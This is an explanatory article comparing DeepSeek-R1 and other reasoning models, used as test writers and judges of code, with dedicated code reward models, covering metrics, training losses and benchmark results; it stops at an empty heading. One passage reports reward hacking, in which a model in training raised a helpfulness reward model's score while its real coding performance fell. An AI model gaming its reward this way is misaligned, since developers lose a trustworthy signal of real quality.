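# Large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 as verifiers and judges of code, compared with dedicated reward models

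## What it means to grade code, and how graders are compared

Grading a program means estimating whether it does what its task requires. Programmers have long done this with tests, running the program on chosen inputs and comparing each output with the required output. A program's pass rate is the share of a reference set of tests that it passes, and a program with a pass rate of 1 counts as correct.

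Language models that write code have increased the demand for grading it. A developer can sample dozens of candidate programs for one task and keep the best. A laboratory can train a model by rewarding it whenever its program works, which requires millions of grades. If they have a good test suite, both can run it. Otherwise they need another verifier, meaning any system that estimates whether a program is correct, with or without running it. They can use a general reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, or a reward model built specifically for grading. Which of the two grades code better depends a good deal on how the reasoning model is used and what the grades are for.

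### Why running the tests is not always an option

Good tests are scarce. *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls the shortage of problems with ready-made tests a clear bottleneck, and *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) finds the same shortage even in curated collections of programming-contest problems. Existing tests can also give wrong verdicts. Software projects often publish tests alongside their bug fixes, but *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) notes that these are often overly specific and occasionally unrelated to the bug, so a correct fix can fail them. A suite with too few tests can also pass a program that fails on unusual inputs.

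Getting the code to run can also be difficult. A contest solution is typically one file that reads input and prints an answer, but code from a working project may need particular versions of a hundred libraries, a database, or a graphics card. *SetupX* (2026) counts a project as running only if its own tests and documented commands execute in a reproducible container with no failure caused by the setup. Looser checks miss many failures. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of the repositories SetupX examined passed a static check for missing imports, but only 38% passed when the container had to import their dependencies.

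Coding agents are improving at this job, but the remaining failures are hard to eliminate. The same paper reports that SetupX succeeded on 92% of 100 Python repositories, against 73% for Anthropic's Claude Code. In *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026), the best method still failed on 38 of 200 repositories, though 17 of those failures came largely from a mismatch over which tests to collect. Missing or conflicting dependencies made up 63.1% of the failures that *HerAgent* (2026) classified. Agents did worse on research code. In *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), they got even a minimal run on a CPU working for only 51.7% to 58.6% of the repositories where such a run was possible.

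Tests can be slow even when everything runs. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) timed full test suites on CodeContests, a set of competitive-programming problems, at about 3 programs a second. A small reward model with 1.5 billion parameters graded about 23 a second on hardware of roughly equal price, but it was much less accurate. Choosing among 64 candidates with the full suite yielded a correct program 20.7% of the time, compared with 6.3% for the reward model. People therefore have good reason to trust tests, and other verifiers are useful mainly when tests are missing, unreliable or too slow.

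### DeepSeek-R1 and its distills

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Its training relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts toward those with higher rewards. DeepSeek-AI's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes computing the reward for code by compiling the program and running it against predefined tests. *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, in Science News, gives the reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The coding problems were about 17,000 contest questions and 8,000 bug fixes drawn from GitHub issues, each with unit tests.

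DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in this part of the training, citing reward hacking, where the model in training finds answers that score well without being good. It documented this problem with the reward model it used for general helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell.

DeepSeek also ran into the shortage of tests. To prepare its first batch of worked coding examples, it gathered 7,655 problems from two contest sites that do not publish their test cases. It had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write small programs that generate test inputs. It then discarded every test that known-correct submissions failed, and from the rest selected tests that known-incorrect submissions failed. This procedure depends on a stock of human submissions with known verdicts, which a new task does not have. The *DeepSeek-R1*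 paper also says that long evaluation times limited the use of large-scale reinforcement learning in software engineering, and that R1 was not hugely better there than its predecessor.

An R1 distill is a smaller model that DeepSeek fine-tuned to imitate R1's output. There are six, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and built on the openly available Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 samples, about 211,000 of which were about code, and did not use reinforcement learning on them. They appeal to researchers who study verifiers because they already write out their reasoning and the smaller ones take less compute to train further.

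R1's training was not aimed at producing a grader. On coding tasks, R1 received rewards for writing programs that pass tests, and none of the reasoning tasks DeepSeek lists requires a verdict on someone else's program. Bug fixing comes closest, since a model has to find a fault before it can repair it. Whether skill at writing code carries over to judging it is therefore an empirical question. R1 is also an older model, so a comparison it lost in early 2025 may turn out differently with the reasoning models of late 2026.

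### Four uses of a reasoning model, and the alternative

**Writing tests.** The model reads the task and writes test inputs with the outputs it expects. A computer runs each candidate program on these tests, and the program's score is the share it passes. Ficek and colleagues asked for ten tests per problem and allowed three seconds for each. This is the only one of the four uses that runs code, so it catches crashes and timeouts that a reader might overlook. It also has all the problems with environments described above, and if the model gets an expected output wrong, correct programs will fail that test.

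In pairwise judging, the model acts as a judge that reads two candidate programs, without running them, and says in text which is better. The order in which the programs appear can sway the answer, so when DeepSeek built the data for its helpfulness reward model, it had the judge compare each pair four times and randomized which answer came first. To rank a longer list, one can compare every pair and count wins, as Venkatkrishna and colleagues do. That takes 10 comparisons for 5 programs and 2,016 for 64, each with its own chain of thought.

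In **pointwise scoring**, the judge sees a single program and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict. The computation required grows only linearly with the number of candidates. But the model has to score programs consistently without seeing others for comparison, and on a coarse scale many programs get the same score.

One can train an R1 distill to give correct verdicts instead of only prompting it. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained distills of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters this way. The result is a reasoning reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

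The usual alternative to all of these is a scalar reward model, a language model trained on preferences between better and worse answers to output a single number. It processes the task and the program in one pass without generating text, so it leaves no reasoning to check. The compute it needs depends on the length of the program and not on how elaborate the tests would have been, which explains the speed that Orlanski and colleagues measured.

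### Measuring a verifier: a worked example

A verifier can be tested on one task with five programs, A to E, whose pass rates on the reference tests are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Ficek and colleagues built their benchmarks this way. They had GPT-4o write many solutions, some correct and some deliberately flawed, to problems from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP. They then ran the reference tests and, for each problem, kept programs with pass rates near those five values. The scores below are from a hypothetical verifier that has never seen the reference tests.

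| Program | Pass rate | True place | Verifier's score | Verifier's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 2 | 0.8 | 3 |
| C | 0.50 | 3 | 0.9 | 2 |
| D | 0.25 | 4 | 0.3 | 5 |
| E | 0.00 | 5 | 0.4 | 4 |

Top-1 accuracy measures whether the verifier ranked the truly best program first. It did, so it gets full credit. Bottom-1 accuracy measures whether the verifier ranked the truly worst program last. It ranked D last, but E is the worst, so it gets no credit. Each measure is then averaged over all the problems in the benchmark.

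Pairwise accuracy uses more of the ordering. Five programs make ten pairs, and the verifier orders eight of them correctly, all except B with C and D with E. Kendall's tau turns this count into a correlation by subtracting the wrong pairs from the right ones and dividing by the total, which gives (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Spearman's rho instead uses each program's place in the ranking. It is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the gap between a program's true place and the verifier's place, and *n* is the number of programs. Four programs are one place off here, so the sum of *d*² is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Both measures are 1 for a perfect order, around 0 for a random one and −1 for a complete reversal. Because the same ranking can have a rho of 0.8 and a tau of 0.6, comparing one paper's rho with another's tau would be a mistake.

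Mean absolute error measures how far each score lies from the true pass rate, regardless of rank. The gaps here are 0, 0.05, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.4, which average 0.18. It suits a verifier that runs tests, because the verifier's score is already the share of tests passed. A scalar reward model's scores have no natural unit, so Ficek and colleagues first rescale them using the highest and lowest scores the model gave on each problem.

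Each metric needs a rule for ties, which are common because a verifier that runs ten tests can produce only eleven different scores. Suppose A and C had both scored 1.0. The right program would then tie for first, and Top-1 would give half credit, the average result of picking between the two at random. For Spearman's rho, A and C would each get rank 1.5, and the value would drop from 0.8 to about 0.72. Venkatkrishna and colleagues use tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts the denominator for ties, and it would fall from 0.6 to about 0.53.

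Raw percentages can be hard to compare across benchmarks. Guessing gives a Top-1 accuracy of 20% with five programs but 50% with two. In *Aletheia*, where lists of two, three, four and five programs are equally common, guessing scores 32.08%. How close the best wrong program comes to being correct matters at least as much. *Aletheia* has easy lists, where the best wrong program passes at most half the tests, and hard ones, where the wrong programs pass 70% to 90%.

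The reference order is also partly a convention. If the tests are good, A is clearly better than the rest. It is less clear that B is better than C, because one small slip can make a program fail half the tests, while a badly misconceived program can pass most of them. For this reason, Ficek and colleagues removed programs that failed every test because of a syntax error or similar fault. They suggest that reward models may do poorly at ordering wrong programs partly because that order is subjective. This uncertainty affects Spearman's rho and Bottom-1, but has little effect on Top-1.

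### Choosing a winner and training a model

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N candidate programs and the user keeps only the one the verifier ranks highest. The verifier in the example picks A, so its mistakes in ordering the other four don't affect the result. A verifier that ordered the programs B, A, C, D, E would do better on every measure of the whole order, with nine of the ten pairs right, a tau of 0.8 and a rho of 0.9, but the user would get B, which fails a quarter of its tests.

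Orlanski and colleagues measure selection with best-of-*k*, the chance that the top-ranked program among *k* randomly drawn candidates is correct. It equals the number of draws in which a correct program ranks first, divided by the number of possible draws. When two of the five candidates are drawn, the verifier that ranks A first succeeds in 4 of the 10 possible draws, the ones that contain A. The verifier that ranks B above A succeeds in 3. When all five are drawn, the first verifier scores 1 and the second scores 0, so a single overrated wrong program lowers the score more in a larger pool.

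Training uses every grade. Under GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, the model writes a group of answers to one question (16 in R1's case). Each answer's reward becomes an "advantage": subtract the group's average, then divide by its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes answers of that kind more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Treating the five programs as a group gives these values:

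| Program | Advantage from true pass rates | From the verifier's scores | From R1's 1-or-0 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.41 | +1.15 | +2.00 |
| B | +0.71 | +0.43 | −0.50 |
| C | 0.00 | +0.79 | −0.50 |
| D | −0.71 | −1.36 | −0.50 |
| E | −1.41 | −1.01 | −0.50 |

The mistakes that did no harm in selection now train the model wrongly. C, which fails half its tests, is reinforced more strongly than B, and E, which passes nothing, is penalized less than D. The last column shows the weakness of pass-or-fail testing, which treats a near miss the same as a total failure. If all the programs in a group fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group.

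Shum and colleagues tested two verifiers for software-engineering agents that performed almost equally well at selecting among attempts, with gains of 4.7% and 4.5%. When they used each as a training reward, one supported steady improvement and the other made training unstable until it collapsed. The verifier that caused the collapse was worse at separating successful attempts from failed ones. Its AUC, the chance that a random success outscores a random failure, was 0.095 lower. It was also about three times worse calibrated, meaning that its scores matched the real odds of success less well. If only 60% of attempts scored 0.9 succeed, training rewards those attempts too much. Since the verifiers differed in both respects, the comparison cannot show which flaw caused the collapse.

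Ranking programs in the right order may not be enough. Suppose a verifier scores our five programs 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 but uses the full range from 0 to 1 on other tasks. Its rho and tau are both 1, but its scores barely separate a correct program from a worthless one. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that learning slows when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the model being trained is likely to produce. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance in those scores. A model can therefore learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a much less accurate one. The strongest form of the result assumes a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, but experiments with real models of up to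 8 billion parameters were consistent with it. Those experiments concerned human preferences in general, not code.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues argue that comparing verifiers directly, by training a model with each one, is expensive and also noisy, because the outcome depends on both the quality of the reward and what the model could already do, and some models improve even under random rewards. They instead use Top-1 selection as a proxy for best-of-N performance and Kendall's tau-b as a proxy for usefulness in training, though they call both imperfect. Accuracy over several candidates predicts best-of-N results better than accuracy on pairs does, but the correlation is still weak.

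## How dedicated code reward models are built

A scalar reward model starts as an ordinary language model, often one that already writes code. At each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, which encodes the text so far. A final layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with a much smaller one that computes a single number, a weighted sum of the list. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the usual recipe, which uses only the number at the last token because the model has not processed the whole program before then.

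At first the new layer's weights are arbitrary, so the model needs examples. Deciding that a program deserves a 7.3 is hard, but establishing that it is better than another is often easy, so each training example contains a task, a better program and a worse one. Training adjusts the model until the better program tends to get the higher score.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Most of these models learn from their pairs through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It converts two scores into the probability that one program is better than the other:

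P(A is better than C) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(C)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *r* is the model's score for a program on the given task. The loss, which training minimizes, is −log P for the pair's true order. Suppose A is the program from the earlier example that passes every test, and C is the one that passes half.

| Score for A | Score for C | Gap | P(A is better) | Loss | Weight in training (1 − P) |
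|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |

The last column shows how much each pair changes the model during training. The change is largest for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order and very small for pairs it already ranks correctly with confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) compares this to picking hard examples for extra practice.

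The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, and adding a different constant for each task would not change any of the probabilities. A score of 2.0 therefore does not mean "correct", and it need not mean the same thing on two different tasks. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends evaluating reward models by their accuracy on unseen pairs, their calibration and their effect in use, rather than treating the raw score as an absolute measure. The lack of a fixed zero point does not matter when ranking candidates for one task or training with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. It is a problem when deciding whether to accept a single program, because the loss provides no cut-off.

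Some losses give the scores an absolute scale. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026) trains an existing reward model further and compares the Bradley-Terry loss with the squared loss (σ(*r*) − label)², where the label is 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails. With the squared loss, σ(*r*) estimates the chance of passing, so a score *r* of 2.0 means about an 88% chance.

### AceCodeRM: pairs from synthetic tests

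The formula does not specify where the pairs should come from. Test results are the obvious source for code, but tests are scarce, so *AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write them. It started with about 124,000 Python entries from three public datasets. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each entry as a self-contained question in the style of LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview problems, and wrote about 20 tests for it.

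Many of these tests expected the wrong output. To filter them, the team had a stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, solve each question. They deleted every test that its solution failed, then dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests. This left 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each.

To get programs of varying quality, they sampled 16 per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which they later trained into the smaller of their two reward models, and ran them all. They kept a pair only if the better program passed more than 80% of the tests, the worse one passed at least one, and their pass rates differed by more than 40 percentage points. They excluded programs that passed no tests because a small syntax error or a missing package often caused the failure. This left about 300,000 pairs from the 46,618 questions that had at least one qualifying pair. Training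 the 7-billion-parameter AceCodeRM on these pairs took a day on eight A100 GPUs. The other version has 32 billion parameters.

Of the ten possible pairs among programs A to E, this rule would keep two, A with C and A with D. B's pass rate is too close to A's, E passes no tests, and only A passes more than 80%. AceCodeRM therefore learned to separate good programs from clearly flawed ones, but it was not trained to rank two bad programs or to recognize one that fails every test. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the same loss but require the better program to pass every test and the worse one to fail at least one, which would pair A with each of the other four. They report that the AceCodeRM rule gave worse results in both selection and training.

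A deeper weakness is that these labels record agreement between two language models. A wrong test is kept if GPT-4o-mini and the Qwen model misread the question in the same way, and a correct test is discarded if only the Qwen model errs. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) counts this approach among those that rely on "circular consensus mechanisms" and so produce brittle or wrong tests.

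However, when Zeng and colleagues used the reward model to choose among 16 programs by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the filter raised the average result over several benchmarks from 45.2% to 47.7%. The starting model mattered more. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 instead of Qwen2.5-Coder reached only 41.6%, which the team attributes to Qwen having been trained on much more code.

### Themis-RM: pairs from developers' own changes

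Pairs built from test results can contain only code that runs on its own, and most code in real projects does not. Paul and colleagues built Themis-RM, released in May 2026, to score that code as well and to grade more than correctness. It comes in six sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all built on the open Qwen3 models. They trained it on more than 350,000 pairs of programs in eight languages: C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. The pairs cover five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security.

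GitHub is the largest source, with 126,586 pairs. When a developer commits a change that fixes a bug or speeds up a function, the old file can serve as the worse program and the new file as the better one. The team kept single-file changes that had been merged and not later reverted, and asked several language models to confirm that each change had one clear purpose. Commits don't come with a task, so a language model wrote one that either version could plausibly answer.

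Other pairs came from planting bugs in correct answers (about 55,000), from fixes to insecure code, and from contest solutions in which one program was at least five times as efficient as the other. Labeling the GitHub code didn't require running it, because the label rests on a developer's decision that the change was an improvement. This makes far more code usable, but the developer's decision is weaker evidence of correctness than a good test suite.

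The better program in a pair can depend on which of the five criteria is used, since a faster program may be harder to read. Paul and colleagues deal with this by putting the criterion in the prompt, ahead of the task, so a user can request separate scores for security and readability. About 65% of the training examples named exactly one criterion, 20% listed them all and 15% named none. The benefit was modest. On the team's own benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the better program 89.8% of the time, against 87.9% for a version trained without these instructions. Most of the gain disappeared when the prompt listed all five criteria.

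Training had two stages, a warm-up on more than 110,000 general preferences about matters such as helpfulness and relevance, followed by the code pairs. Both stages used the Bradley-Terry loss with two additions:

Loss = −log σ(*r*(better) − *r*(worse)) − λ log *p*(better) + μ (*r*(better) + *r*(worse))²

The constants λ and μ weight the added terms. In the λ term, *p*(better) is the probability that the model would write the better program. This term preserves the model's ability to write code while it learns to grade, which keeps its hidden states from encoding only a shortcut that separates the training pairs.

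The μ term discourages extreme scores. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 add up to 2.5, so the penalty is 6.25μ, while 0.75 and −0.75 have the same gap but add up to zero, so there is no penalty. The term therefore sets the constant that the Bradley-Terry formula leaves undetermined. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign on this term, which would encourage extreme scores, but the text describes it as a restraint.) Setting μ to 0.1 or 0.5 pushed the scores too close together and lowered accuracy, especially when ranking longer lists. Without the two additions, the average accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 89.8% to 87.2%.

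### The general-purpose models used for comparison

Studies of code verifiers often include reward models trained to grade answers of every kind, and NVIDIA's Nemotron models are among the most common. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model trained on only about 10,000 examples, which people had rated on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the paper on the dataset, explains that the model's last layer outputs five numbers and that training reduces the squared error between them and the human ratings, instead of using the Bradley-Terry loss. NVIDIA argues that rating attributes separately makes a model less likely to mistake length for helpfulness. When Ficek and colleagues tested this reward model on code, they used only its correctness score.

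Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, released later in 2024, combines the two approaches. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the best results came from training on helpfulness ratings first and then on preference pairs, with a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that gives more weight to strong preferences. For the next generation, built on Llama 3.3, NVIDIA collected human preferences over a wider range of tasks and languages (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025).

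In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million pairs, more than 80 times as many as AceCodeRM had. They selected these from 40 million pairs, most of which came from public collections. People checked a small share and had a language model run the code when they needed to judge its correctness. Other language models, guided by those human decisions, labelled or filtered the rest.

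Training specifically on code once gave a clear advantage. In the test with 16 programs by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AceCodeRM-7B reached 47.7%, while the best general-purpose model, from the first Skywork generation, reached 42.5%, barely above the 40.9% that Llama achieved with a single attempt. The advantage did not last. On the correctness pairs in the benchmark by Paul and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 87.3% and AceCodeRM-7B scored 82.5%. Skywork-Reward-V2 had a larger dataset but also a newer base model, so the result does not isolate the effect of the dataset.

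### What one number offers, and what it leaves out

A scalar score can take many values, so exact ties are rare, and the model can score one of two similar programs slightly higher. The scores also always form a consistent order, whereas a judge that compares pairs may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Grading takes only one pass per program. However, small differences in score are not necessarily accurate. If two programs are equally correct, the model will still rank one higher, perhaps because of its style.

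Because a scalar reward model scores code in a single pass, it cannot write out intermediate values as it evaluates a program. Suppose a function should add the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, but its loop stops one step early. A reasoning model can try *n* = 3 in its chain of thought and write down the running total, which reaches 1, then 3, instead of the correct answer, 6. A scalar reward model may recognize this error because it is so common, but an error that appears only after many execution steps is harder to catch within a fixed number of layers.

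*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the training signal itself carries little information. The label on a pair shows which answer won but not why, so a model without reasoning tends to learn surface features that correlate with winning. The criteria in the Themis-RM prompts supply part of the reason by naming the quality at issue, but they don't identify the faulty line. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Paul and colleagues consider scalar models well suited to grading code, and found that reasoning reward models made poor use of their extra computation when they scored programs one at a time.

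Dependence on the training pairs is easier to measure. AceCodeRM-32B, which was trained on self-contained Python questions, picked the better program in 97.9% of pairs with bugs planted in HumanEval solutions, but in only 43.2% of pairs from GitHub commits, which is below chance. Paul and colleagues also trained versions of their 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 pairs each. The version trained only on Python scored 86.0% on Python and 69.8% on C++. Spreading the same number of pairs over all eight languages raised the C++ score to 83.6% and lowered the Python score by less than a point. The full Themis-RM does very well on GitHub commits, but the team mined those test pairs with the same procedure as its training pairs, although from other repositories and later dates, so the results are little evidence of how well it judges unfamiliar kinds of code.

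## Reasoning models as writers of tests

DeepSeek-R1 compares best with reward models when it writes tests. Most of the evidence comes from a 2025 study by Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA, in which 17 models graded the same programs. Thirteen language models, including R1 and one of its distills, wrote tests, and four reward models scored the programs directly. R1 beat all four reward models on every measure. Its lead was small at finding the best program and larger at finding the worst, but most of the larger lead came from running code, which models without long reasoning can also do.

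### Turning two benchmarks into ranking sets

The programs answer problems from HumanEval, which has 164 exercises in writing a short Python function from a description, and MBPP, which has 974 basic programming problems. Both have few reference tests, but their extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, have many more. Ficek and colleagues converted all four into ranking sets.

| Ranking set | Problems | Reference tests per problem | Programs per problem |
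|---|---|---|---|
| HE-R | 164 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| HE-R+ | 164 | 764.1 | 5 |
| MBPP-R | 974 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| MBPP-R+ | 378 | 108.5 | 5 |

GPT-4o wrote most of the programs, and the prompt for flawed ones suggested mistakes such as ignoring the last element of a list, mishandling negative numbers or introducing rounding errors. The team then chose a set with evenly spread pass rates, keeping the faster of any two programs that tied. When GPT-4o's programs did not cover enough of the range, the team supplied the missing ones by hand, 25 in all. The benchmark's own reference solution always ranked first.

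HE-R and MBPP-R have fewer programs per problem because a small number of tests allows few distinct pass rates. Three tests, for example, allow only four pass rates (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), so these two sets have between two and five programs per problem.

Each test writer received the task, two worked examples and a request for ten assertions, which are lines of code that check whether the function returns the expected output for a given input. The same ten tests then graded every program for that problem. The reward models received the task and one program at a time.

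### Finding the best program and the worst

In this table, the first figure in each cell is for HE-R+ and the second is for MBPP-R+. Guessing would give 20% on Top-1 and Bottom-1.

| Model | Method | Top-1 (%) | Spearman's rho | Bottom-1 (%) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | tests | 88.2 / 79.9 | 0.85 / 0.78 | 84.0 / 80.1 | 0.18 / 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | tests | 83.8 / 77.5 | 0.85 / 0.74 | 81.4 / 75.7 | 0.20 / 0.21 |
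| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | tests | 78.2 / 70.1 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 74.1 / 68.5 | 0.22 / 0.24 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | score | 77.4 / 74.9 | 0.68 / 0.57 | 53.5 / 39.2 | 0.23 / 0.26 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | score | 68.3 / 70.9 | 0.65 / 0.52 | 62.8 / 40.5 | 0.23 / 0.27 |
| Nemotron4-340B-Reward | score | 76.2 / 75.1 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 59.2 / 46.0 | 0.23 / 0.25 |

R1 identified the best program more often than the strongest reward model did, by 6.4 percentage points on HE-R+ (about ten of 164 problems) and 2.4 on MBPP-R+ (about nine of 378). If the problems are treated as a random sample, the standard errors are roughly four and three points, so chance alone could explain both leads. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025 and the newest model in the study, had a more convincing lead of 10.8 points on HE-R+.

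The Bottom-1 gaps are far too large to be chance. R1 put the worst program last more often than the best reward model did, by 18.6 percentage points on HE-R+ and 29.7 on MBPP-R+.

The models differ little in mean absolute error, and none is very accurate by this measure. With pass rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a verifier that gave every program 0.5 would have an error of 0.30. R1's estimates of the pass rate were off by about 0.20 on average.

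R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did not keep R1's lead. On MBPP-R+ it found the best program less often than AceCodeRM-32B (70.1% against 74.9%) and slightly less often than AceCodeRM-7B. But it ranked the programs much better than AceCodeRM-32B, with a rho of 0.65 against 0.57 and a Bottom-1 of 68.5% against 39.2%.

The Bottom-1 gap is even wider on HE-R and MBPP-R, for which the study has no o3-mini results. The number of programs varies between problems, and a guess succeeds with probability 1/*k* on a problem with *k* programs, so the chance rate is the average of 1/*k*. HE-R has 742 programs for 164 problems, an average of 4.52. Its chance rate is therefore at least 1/4.52, or 22%, and at most 25%, which it reaches if every problem has either two programs or five. The same calculation for the 3,249 programs in MBPP-R gives between 30% and 37%.

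| Model | HE-R Top-1 | HE-R Bottom-1 | MBPP-R Top-1 | MBPP-R Bottom-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.9 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 79.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.8 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 73.0 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 80.5 | 29.3 | 75.8 | 38.6 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 71.3 | 18.9 | 71.2 | 35.7 |
| Nemotron4-340B-Reward | 82.9 | 20.7 | 66.0 | 37.5 |
| Guessing | 22–25 | 22–25 | 30–37 | 30–37 |

On HE-R, the reward models identified the worst program about as well as guessing would, although they found the best one 71% to 83% of the time. The fourth reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, scored 16.5% on HE-R and 24.9% on MBPP-R.

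### What running the code adds, and what reasoning adds

Unlike the reward models, R1 writes out its reasoning, and a computer runs the tests it writes. The study also included ordinary language models that wrote tests without a long chain of thought, which helps separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of running tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was among the best of these ordinary models.

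| Measure (%) | Best reward model | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's tests | R1's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-1, HE-R+ | 62.8 | 80.7 | 81.4 |
| Bottom-1, MBPP-R+ | 46.0 | 73.9 | 75.7 |
| Top-1, HE-R+ | 77.4 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Top-1, MBPP-R+ | 75.1 | 68.5 | 77.5 |

Qwen's tests have nearly all of the advantage that R1's have at finding the worst program (17.9 of the 18.6 points on HE-R+ and 27.9 of the 29.7 on MBPP-R+). Even Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest test writer in the study, was slightly better than Nemotron4-340B-Reward at finding the worst program on both extended sets, though it found the best HE-R+ program only 55.9% of the time, against 76.2% for Nemotron.

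A comparison between two related models supports the same conclusion. AceCodeRM-7B was built from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which the study also tested as a test writer. On MBPP-R+, the reward model was better at finding the best program (70.9% to 60.1%), but Qwen's tests were far better at finding the worst (68.3% to 40.5%). On HE-R+, the tests were better at both, though by only 2.9 points at finding the best program.

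Top-1 depends much more on which model writes the tests. Non-reasoning models' tests were roughly level with the best reward models on HE-R+ and worse on MBPP-R+, where the best of them reached 71.4%. R1, o3-mini and the older o1-mini beat every non-reasoning model at Top-1 on both sets. Ficek and colleagues conclude that reasoning significantly improves test writing. That is plausible, but R1 has about twenty times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and they did not test the non-reasoning model that DeepSeek trained to make R1.

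The fairest test of reasoning in the study is between R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, two models of the same size and family. The distill was better at Top-1 by 3.3 points on HE-R+ and 1.3 on MBPP-R+. It was worse at Bottom-1 by 3.4 and 6.5 points, and its rho was lower on both sets. Fine-tuning on R1's output therefore brought little or no benefit in writing tests, at least at this size. (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also beat the distill on every HE-R+ measure.)

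### Why reward models misplace the worst program

Ficek and colleagues explain this by arguing that the order of wrong programs is partly subjective. For example, a function that returns every answer with the wrong sign would rank last, although a programmer could fix it in seconds. The benchmark's design also favors test writers, because the share of generated tests a program passes estimates the quantity that sets the reference order, while a reward model's score estimates something else.

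Ten tests written by R1 reproduced an order set by hundreds of other tests, picking out the same worst program about four times in five, so the order can't be arbitrary. How often a program fails is a stable property of the program, but it is still unclear whether that is the property a user cares about.

The choice of training pairs may also explain part of this weakness, since AceCodeRM's pairs included no programs that failed every test. It can't explain all of it, because NVIDIA's reward models have the same weakness and were not trained on those pairs.

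The selection rule may help to explain the collapse on HE-R. It fills last place with a program that passes some tests but fewer than a tenth of them, or with the lowest scorer if there is none. Such programs are possible with 764 tests but not with ten or fewer. HE-R's last place therefore probably goes more often to programs that fail every test, which would include those with simple slips like a wrong sign. Test writers may also have had some help on the smaller sets. The one MBPP problem that the paper prints includes a sample assertion, and if samples like it are among the three reference tests, a model that repeats them is running some of the tests used to rank the programs.

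A low Bottom-1 can also make an ordering look worse than it is. A verifier that ranked five programs correctly except for swapping the last two would have a Bottom-1 of zero and a rho of 0.9. The reward models recovered much of the order on the extended sets, with rho values of 0.52 to 0.68.

The Top-1 comparison may also be biased. The best program in each group is the benchmark's own solution, while GPT-4o wrote nearly all the others. Unlike tests, a reward model can detect differences in style between the two, which could raise or lower its Top-1 score depending on which style it scores higher.

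### More tests

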